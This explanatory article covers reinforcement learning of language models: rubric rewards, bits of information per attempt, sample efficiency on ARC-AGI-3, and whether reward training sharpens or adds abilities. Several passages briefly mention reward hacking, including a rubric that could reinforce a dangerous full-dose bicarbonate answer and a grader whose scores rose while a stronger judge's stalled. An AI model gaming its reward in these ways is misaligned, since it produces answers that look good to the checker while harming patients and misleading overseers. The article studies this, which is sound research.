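One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows the score, under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, of an answer that calculates the total correctly and then recommends giving all of it.

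| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
| Explains why a partial dose comes first | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Shows the calculation, then adjusts the dose for safety | Important | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
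| Says that the values call for caution | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | No |

The answer scores 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32. The rubric lets the model learn from the differences between 16 wrong answers, whereas the model would learn nothing from them if the reward checked only the dose. But if the other 15 answers score below 0.32, GRPO will make this dangerous answer more likely.

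Designers have several ways to deal with this. HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors, subtracts points for harmful content, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In some systems, one serious fault overrides the rest of the score. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single grade from 1 to 10. This did better overall than adding up the weights, but it makes it harder to tell how the judge reached its grade.

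### How much the rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. All three rubric methods in the table used the single grade.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
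| Doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points over a plain grade, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so most of the improvement came from the reference answer. A rubric made without a reference answer beat the reference-based grade by only 0.3 points, although the paper calls this gain significant.

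The number of criteria seemed to matter more than the weights. In a further test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than criteria written for each question.

In the main experiments, training with rubrics raised HealthBench scores by up to a relative 31% over training with a judge's grade alone. GPT-4o mini both gave the training rewards and graded the test, so part of this gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. A relative gain of 7% on multiple-choice science questions is less open to this objection.

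Gunjal and colleagues found that doctors' criteria were no better than a model's. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that doctors could still improve rubrics that a model had drafted. Models trained with the edited rubrics did better than those trained with the original drafts, probably because the doctors removed ambiguities and corrected mistakes.

### Choosing and changing the criteria

A model learns nothing from a criterion that all 16 answers in a group meet, because the criterion adds the same amount to every reward and GRPO subtracts it. An unreliable criterion can be worse, because if the judge marks the same answer differently each time, the model may learn from random noise. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and this noise.

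*RAR^2* (2026) therefore keeps only criteria on which the judge is consistent and the answers differ. This method beat three others, including Gunjal and colleagues', on all three benchmarks tested. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 3.48% higher than theirs on HealthBench. Its results also varied the least between runs in eight of ten comparisons.

A criterion that the model almost never meets doesn't help distinguish its answers either, but it may be the one the model most needs to learn. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu et al., 2026) adds such criteria to the question as hints. It keeps a hinted answer only if its full rubric score is above the average for ordinary answers, then trains the model to give similar answers without the hint. Compared with standard rubric training, this raised average scores by 1.3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for a 14-billion-parameter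 model, with a gain of 6.0 points on a creative writing test. These hints require only a description of a good answer, unlike those in mathematics that are taken from worked solutions.

Criteria can also become less useful as a model improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a second model alongside the policy to write new criteria at each step. According to *EvoRS* (2026), most methods of this kind change the criteria but not how they score each one or combine the scores.

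There is a theoretical reason to keep changing a rubric's criteria. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some true standard of quality that the list misses completely. They use the proof to argue that rubrics are better than single scores, but it applies equally to a fixed rubric. Most rubric methods also combine the criteria into a single score before training.

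### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge may mark answers more carefully if it has to explain its marks. Chen and colleagues describe RM-R1, a judge that writes criteria specific to the question and then checks the answer against each one. In another method, the model that answers the question first writes its own criteria and uses them as a guide.

Goel and colleagues tested a reasoning judge on research plans. One model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with criteria for a good plan, and another model narrowed the criteria to ten. A 30-billion-parameter model then learned to write plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them. The grader first listed a plan's weaknesses. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific and using time and money efficiently, and listed any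 that the plan broke. The plan got credit for the criterion only if the grader listed none. Listing weaknesses first made the grader stricter and brought its marks closer to those of a stronger model.

The copy could grade plans better than it could write them because it had criteria based on the finished study, while the model writing the plan had only the goal. Goel and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on a 4-billion-parameter model, using Claude Sonnet 4 to grade the results.

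| Training | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating summaries of the published methods | 3.4% |
| Rewards from the general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Rewards from the goal's own criteria only | 19.8% |
| Rewards from both | 29.7% |

The experts spent 225 hours comparing 100 pairs of plans, and preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter model's plans to the original model's 70% of the time. They also rated 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. But they found the trained model's plans more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons, and clearer to carry out in 43.7%. The grader was poor at judging cost and effort, which may be why the plans became more complicated. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising while a stronger judge's did not, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

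A panel of three leading models agreed only weakly with the experts, scoring 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This may be enough for training, where errors can average out over thousands of plans, but it is a poor basis for judging a single plan. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study measured what experts prefer rather than which plans produce better research. The criteria also come from what the original researchers did, so a plan with a better but quite different approach could lose marks.

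### Making more tasks checkable

Some researchers would rather extend automatic checks to more tasks than rely on a judge's opinion. The clearest success is formal proof, where AlphaProof could train on millions of its own proofs because a program checked every one. Software tests provide a similar check for much of programming, although a program can pass its tests and still be hard to read or maintain.

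Goel and colleagues credit well-defined objectives and automatic evaluation with the scientific breakthroughs of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by repeatedly changing them and scoring the results. But they argue that most research doesn't fit inside an environment built in advance, and that designing the experiment and deciding what to measure are often the hardest parts.

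Another option is to collect questions with known answers from more fields. Gunjal and colleagues cite General-Reasoner, which was trained on 200,000 questions in areas including physics, finance and policy and gained ten points on a broad knowledge test. Med-RLVR was trained on multiple-choice medical questions and was more accurate than models trained by imitation. This approach works well when the questions resemble the real task, but a doctor seeing a patient has no list of answers to choose from. A model could get every exam question right and still fail to ask about an allergy or explain when to seek urgent help.

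A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it was worth proving. Making a task checkable often means checking only part of it, and the rest may still need a judge.

Some systems therefore combine programmatic checks with judged rewards. Chen and colleagues describe RLR³, which sends each criterion to a program or a judge, whichever suits it. For a travel plan, a program could check the budget and train times, while a judge could decide whether the trip is suitable for a family with small children. StitchCUDA, which writes GPU code, combines rubric scores with rewards for code that runs correctly, so code that only appears to meet the criteria gets no overall reward. The survey also cites a study in which training on a mix of closed questions with automatic checks and open questions with rubrics worked better than training on either alone.

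## How much can be learned from one success or failure?

A rubric can separate 16 answers into many grades, but an automatic check usually has only two outcomes. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result therefore gives a learner at most one bit on average, however long the attempt was.

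### Bits per token

The philosopher Toby Ord concluded in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reward training gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pre-training does.

In pre-training, a language model predicts the next token and is then given the real one. The model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so the real token provides about 16 bits of information when the model is untrained. This falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 bits once it can also use the preceding text. Ord thinks the figure stays at about 3 bits for most of pre-training.

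In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives one bit of information about whether it succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and its May 2025 version used about 23,000. At one bit per 10,000 tokens, the model receives 30,000 times less information per token than in pre-training. Ord guesses that software tasks that take a person 90 minutes need about a million tokens, which would make the ratio 3 million. For answers of a few hundred tokens, the ratio would be about 1,000.

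Ord stresses that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn less. Partial credit raises the limit, since a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Having a teacher score every token raises the limit much further. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment matters very little.

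### Information at low pass rates

One bit per attempt is the best case, and on hard problems the figure is far lower. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a rare outcome is more informative than a common one. Suppose a problem has one correct answer, to which the model gives probability p. If someone shows it the answer, it gets

I(shown) = −log₂ p

If it learns only whether its own attempt was right, it gets −log₂ p bits when it succeeds, which happens with probability p, and −log₂(1 − p) bits when it fails. The average is

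I(pass or fail) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 1% pass rate, a success carries 6.64 bits of information, while a failure carries only 0.0145 bits because the model was almost certain to fail. The average per attempt is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
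| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |

In the maze, seeing the route gives the robot 20 bits, one for each junction. A coin-flip run gives it about 0.00002.

A model that starts out weak spends much of its training in the top rows of the table. Suppose each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute, as the usual scaling trends suggest. Going from one success in 100,000 to near certainty then takes five such rises, and during the first four, each attempt yields less than half a bit of information on average.

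The effects of long attempts and low pass rates multiply. A 10,000-token attempt with a 1% pass rate yields 0.000008 bits per token, about 370,000 times less than pre-training. This is a good argument for mid-training and for curricula of moderately hard problems, since both raise the pass rate before the long attempts begin.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

Reward training often improves a model noticeably within tens or hundreds of steps, although these figures suggest it should barely work. DeepSeek-R1's training used 512 attempts per step, so ten steps could provide at most 5,120 bits. Pre-training provides that much in about 1,700 tokens, or three or four pages of text, which nobody would expect to make a model better at maths.

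A plausible explanation is that most of the bits in pre-training have little to do with the task. To predict the next word of a proof, a model has to learn about the writer's phrasing, notation and layout as well as the mathematics. A reward for a correct answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. If a model already knows eight equally likely approaches to a problem and only one works, three bits are enough to identify it.

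Imitating full human solutions harmed Qu and colleagues' model, which fits this explanation. But plain imitation worked well for Xie and colleagues, so a signal on every token doesn't always obscure the useful part. Neither experiment measured how much task-relevant information a model took in, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

If it is right, it also implies that reward training can't teach a language model from scratch. A model needs few bits to choose among approaches it already has, but an enormous number to learn a language or the basic facts of chemistry. Even Beam's 100 million rollouts would provide at most 100 million bits if each were scored only as a pass or a fail. A model gets that much from about 33 million tokens of text, and leading models train on tens of trillions.

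Ord has a different guess about why reward training works despite providing so little information. He thinks it teaches narrow skills in great depth but does little for the many areas it doesn't cover. DeepMind's early Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Ord expected later language models to show fewer abilities that their developers hadn't trained for. His explanation is also a conjecture, and it is compatible with the first.

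### Reward training against longer answers

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord turned from information to measured performance. A developer can put more compute into reward training, which is done once, or into inference, by letting the finished model write more tokens each time someone uses it. Ord read the performance gains from each off charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model.

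o1's score on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, or 30 points per tenfold increase. With 100 times more reward training, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Reward training therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain, so it takes about 10,000 times more reward training to match 100 times more inference. In a later chart covering o1 and its successor o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which fits this estimate fairly well.

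While reward training used only a tiny share of total compute, developers could get gains from scaling it up without adding much to the total. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute adds only about 9% to the total. Once reward training uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers were close to the end of the gains that required little extra compute, and some have since used more compute for reward training than for pre-training.

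The shortage of bits doesn't explain these results by itself. If every point on the curve required 10,000 times more compute, the curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis but wouldn't become flatter. It would become flatter if attempts got longer during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, an increase of about one token per step. When response length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the curve's slope is half what it would be with responses of constant length.

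Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reward training helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but advises treating the 10,000 figure cautiously. The figure is based on a few points read from charts whose axes originally had no numbers. Ord confirmed the range using a version OpenAI published with relative compute marked, so the small number of points is the more serious weakness. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues' system had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although it used much less compute than o1 or o3.

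Epoch AI also disputes that long answers will remain a burden. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given score generally falls five to tenfold a year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small distilled models. Falling inference prices also don't show that reward training has become more efficient.

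### How much experience people need

People learn many things from very little practice, and some writers take this as proof that much better sample efficiency is possible. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions; 10 trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times.

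The comparison leaves out several things that people start with or pick up without words, and Patel considers three objections to it.

One argument is that evolution was our pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, so evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network. He thinks it passed on a good way of learning instead. The genome is actually smaller than that, since 3 billion letters at 2 bits each come to 0.75 gigabytes. At 3 bits per token, that equals about 2 billion tokens of text. Even if all of it counts as training data, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens still gets about 4,500 times more data than a person.

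This calculation counts the genome people inherit but leaves out the search that produced it. Evolution went through an enormous number of organisms over billions of years, with survival and reproduction as a very sparse reward. An estimate of how much experience it took to produce human intelligence from nothing should include that whole search, and people then no longer look efficient, though an estimate of how much data a newborn needs should include only the genome.

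Another objection is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf get much less of it and are no less intelligent, so he doubts that sensory data explains the difference.

The remaining objection is that bigger models need less data, and the brain has more connections than current models have parameters. A widely used formula from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla gives the prediction error of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

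L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove. A, B, α and β are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. In a model that uses its compute as efficiently as possible, the second term is β/α, or 0.82, times the third. An infinitely large model would remove the second term, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its old size without increasing the total error. The data could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that model size alone can't close a gap of thousands or millions. That conclusion holds only if the formula stays accurate for models far larger than those used to fit it, and the formula describes only current training methods.

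Patel also points out that models still need a lot of data after pre-training. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and rubrics for a single skill, while an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. This comparison avoids the argument about evolution, because both learners start with a broad education. He accepts that the inefficiency may not matter much commercially, since a developer trains a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions.

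### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k, a standard test of sample efficiency, gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game. The human baseline scores come from a professional tester who practiced each game for about two hours. In 2021 an agent called EfficientZero beat the human score on the median game. DQN, the algorithm behind DeepMind's early Atari results, needed about 500 times more play to reach a similar level.

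EfficientZero had no pre-training, whereas the tester had a lifetime of seeing and handling objects. Counting that prior experience, the agent was the more efficient learner. But besides learning from points, it learned to predict what would happen after each action, so it got information from every screen, whether or not it scored. Most of the 26 games award points often, and the set doesn't include Montezuma's Revenge.

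### New games without new training

In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), a forum thread about Patel's essay, one reader objected that human learning should be compared with in-context learning. A model learns in context when it uses information in its current text without changing its weights. It can often pick up a new programming language this way from a few examples.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, tests this kind of learning. An agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people take when they first play it (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). An agent gets 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than this human baseline.

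The table gives scores on games that the organisers keep hidden from developers. In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The other set-up also preserves the model's earlier reasoning.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
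| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The September scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Faisal (2026) reports the December scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote the rules of each game as short logical statements and used them to plan.

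Memory accounts for a large part of these scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its past reasoning and compress long histories. Zeng and colleagues went further and had models write each game's rules as a program, then test the program against what happened. The models scored about 99% on the public games without any changes to their weights.

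These agents get far more than one bit from an attempt. A screen of 4,096 squares in 16 possible colours holds up to 16,384 bits. Most of a new screen is predictable from the last one, but a single unexpected change can rule out many theories about the game. A policy gradient method with a final reward takes those screens as input but learns only from whether the attempt succeeded.

A trained model can therefore match or beat people at learning a short, unfamiliar game. This is a strong argument against Patel's claim about new skills, but only for skills that can be learned in one session. Developers can also train models on games similar to the secret test games, so some of the efficiency may come from practice. And a model loses what it learns in context when the session ends, unless something saves it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an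 agent that saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with no training on the test games.

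## Does training on rewards teach new abilities or sharpen old ones?

A model that already knows several approaches to a problem can learn which one to use from a few bits of reward. Some researchers think reward training does little more than this. In their view, often called sharpening, the model becomes more likely to write solutions that it could already write occasionally. Others think the model can also learn to solve problems that it could not solve before.

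A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so calling a problem "out of reach" only makes sense with a limit on the number of attempts. Researchers therefore usually compare pass@1 and pass@k, for a large k, before and after training. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training it solves A in 60% of attempts and never solves B.

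| Average over both problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better if it gets one attempt, but the base model solves more problems if it gets 256.

### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition maths and tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

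| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, while the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 43.

Their wider comparison covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of maths problems, as well as models for coding and for maths with images. The trained models scored higher when given few attempts, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

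The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model missed only one of those. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems.

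A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, but current reward training can't.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) got similar results with five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then added three rounds of training in which the model first imitated a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability, and then trained on rewards. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, but the gain depended on the teacher's solutions.

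### Why trained models lose solutions

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 usually falls but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem once in 8 attempts, its pass rate is probably near 1/8. At that rate, its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256. In what Chen and colleagues call overtraining, the further training can still concentrate the model's answers on its most common kind of solution, and the model may then lose the unusual approaches that it needs for other problems.

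Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model got at least 7 of 8 attempts right on 64% of its training problems.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in training, the model began to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the average did not show the gain. Chance explains some of these changes, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

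A further experiment is less open to that objection. The researchers updated the model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed. GRPO makes no update in such cases, so they used a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. They then built a method that gives most weight to unsolved problems and ignores those the model solves often. On the 2025 AIME it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems, while GRPO lowered it to 46.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the method improved on the base model by at most 0.4 points. So it mostly prevented losses, and its single-attempt accuracy was usually lower than GRPO's. This is good evidence that reward training needn't narrow what a model can do, but weaker evidence that it greatly widens it.

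### What pass@k can't show

A correct answer counts as a success even if the model guessed it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing problems that were easy to guess and reading the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. Their coding results are more reliable on this point, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

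Repeated failure can't prove that a model lacks an ability, either. After 1,024 attempts without a success, a pass rate of up to 0.29% is still plausible at the 95% confidence level. Pass@k also counts only correct answers, so it wouldn't detect a new method that a model had learned for problems it could already solve.

### Longer training and new combinations

ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, was an early reply to Yue and colleagues. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL argues that prolonged reward training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar effort, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. When progress stalled, the developers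 replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy, so that the penalty no longer limited further improvement. Accuracy rose by 14.7% on maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are for single attempts, so sharpening could explain them.

Other researchers have built artificial tasks in which they control what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model a set of functions that each transform a string of letters. They then rewarded it for correctly applying two functions in a row. It learned to apply pairs it hadn't trained on, as well as longer chains. This skill also carried over to a different task whose basic operations the model already knew. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results.

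However, the model had to practise combining functions, because in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, reward training on single functions made it better at those functions but didn't teach it to chain them. This may explain why *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained separately on two maths skills usually failed on problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on combined problems, in which the answer to one maths question became part of the next. After practising only two-part problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on three-part ones, compared with 40% after ordinary reward training.

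Abdulsalam and colleagues looked for new methods more directly. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings one rule at a time, such as shortening "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". They then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final letter, and set a limit of 256 tokens, which was too few to solve some problems one rule at a time.

On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge rules, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a". None of its training data contained these shortcuts, and the researchers could check that they were valid. A model that only imitated its own successful attempts found fewer valid shortcuts and many more invalid ones.

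They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. Training again produced valid shortcuts, including one that the training problems had never required. But the model could already do the individual steps, and it solved 39 of 40 circuits when it had enough tokens to write out the steps. It learned a shorter procedure, which it needed only because of the token limit.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman found that reward training produced no new strategies. They first taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, by working backwards, or by either method at random. Reward training then taught the version trained on both methods to use the right one for each puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. The versions trained on one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% and never learned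 the other.

These results fit together fairly well if a new combination of existing steps counts as a new ability. By that definition, reward training can teach new abilities, but only by combining steps the model already has. The disagreement is partly about whether to accept that definition.

### Changing the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) varied the starting model to test how much it affects the results of training on rewards. In the first task, models had to produce a film quotation beginning "life is like a box of chocolates". The researchers used three versions of each model: one unmodified, one fine-tuned to make the quotation more likely, and one fine-tuned to suppress it.

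The sparse reward was 0 unless the response contained the exact quotation, with a deduction for extra text. The dense reward gave partial credit, with more for responses that needed fewer single-character edits to match the quotation. The table shows how often the unmodified models produced the quotation.

| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
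| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the sparse reward, Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. Clay and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B's sparse run as a failure, although its success rate rose about twentyfold. The versions that started with success rates between 8% and 43% all reached at least 92%, and the suppressed versions stayed at zero. This is what the coverage principle predicts, since a model can't learn from a success it never samples.

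The second task, a problem from the 2025 AIME, was to count the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). The first factor is zero for 51 pairs and the second for 67. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

For the dense reward, a 32-billion-parameter judge model checked for five milestones, such as finding the factors and subtracting the repeated pair. Later milestones earned more, up to 0.6 in total. The near miss of 118 also earned 0.6, and the correct answer, 117, earned 1. The researchers deducted points for repeating earlier steps.

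| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer made more likely | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Answer suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit made a large difference to the unmodified model. The suppressed model's average reward also rose to about 0.6, so it seems to have relearned most of the solution without ever giving the right answer.

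These results don't quite contradict the view that reward training can't go beyond the base model, although Clay and colleagues say they do. A model with a 3.9% pass rate is almost certain to succeed within 256 attempts, and one with a 0.48% rate has a 71% chance. By Yue and colleagues' test, the base models already had both abilities. Partial credit also failed whenever the starting pass rate was zero in the researchers' samples. The experiment shows that a dense reward can turn a rare success into a reliable one when a sparse reward can't. The maths reward needed hand-written milestones for a single problem that people had already solved.

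*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a related limit in an agent that uses web pages. None of 18 GRPO runs clearly improved the agent on tasks it had largely mastered. But the same training raised its success rate by 22 points on tasks where it did better by sampling its actions than by always taking the most likely one.

### Gains from random rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved at maths even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from abilities the models already had.

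Clay and colleagues think the range of training problems explains this. A model samples its most likely answers most often, so random rewards go to those answers most often. Training repeatedly on a few similar problems makes those answers even more likely, which helps if they are right. With a wide range of problems, random rewards reinforce all kinds of behaviour and make the model less coherent.

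They tested this with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved after training on 100 maths problems. After training on 10,000 varied chat prompts, it barely improved on one maths test and got worse on another. OLMo 3, a model without Qwen's strong bias towards correct maths, lost ability in every area tested after training on 10,000 varied prompts. When it trained on 100 maths problems, its score on grade-school maths fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions hardly changed.

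The results fit the explanation, but the small sets were also all maths, so the range of problems and their subject changed together. The explanation is also incomplete, because likely answers receive more low random rewards as well as more high ones, and these cancel out on average once the algorithm subtracts a baseline. Something else, perhaps the clipping of large updates, probably favours the likely answers.

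Many of the experiments in this debate use Qwen models, so Shao and colleagues' finding is a good reason to be careful with results across the debate. If random rewards could have produced a gain on a maths benchmark, that gain isn't evidence of a new ability.

### New proofs

AI systems proved open mathematical results in 2026. These proofs show that the finished systems can produce something nobody had written before, but not which stage of training made this possible. A proof may combine familiar steps, and the base model might also have found it with enough attempts. To find out, readers would need the developer to publish how it trained the system and how often the model succeeded before reward training, given the same tools and number of attempts. DeepMind did explain how it trained AlphaProof, but people had already solved the Olympiad problems it was tested on.

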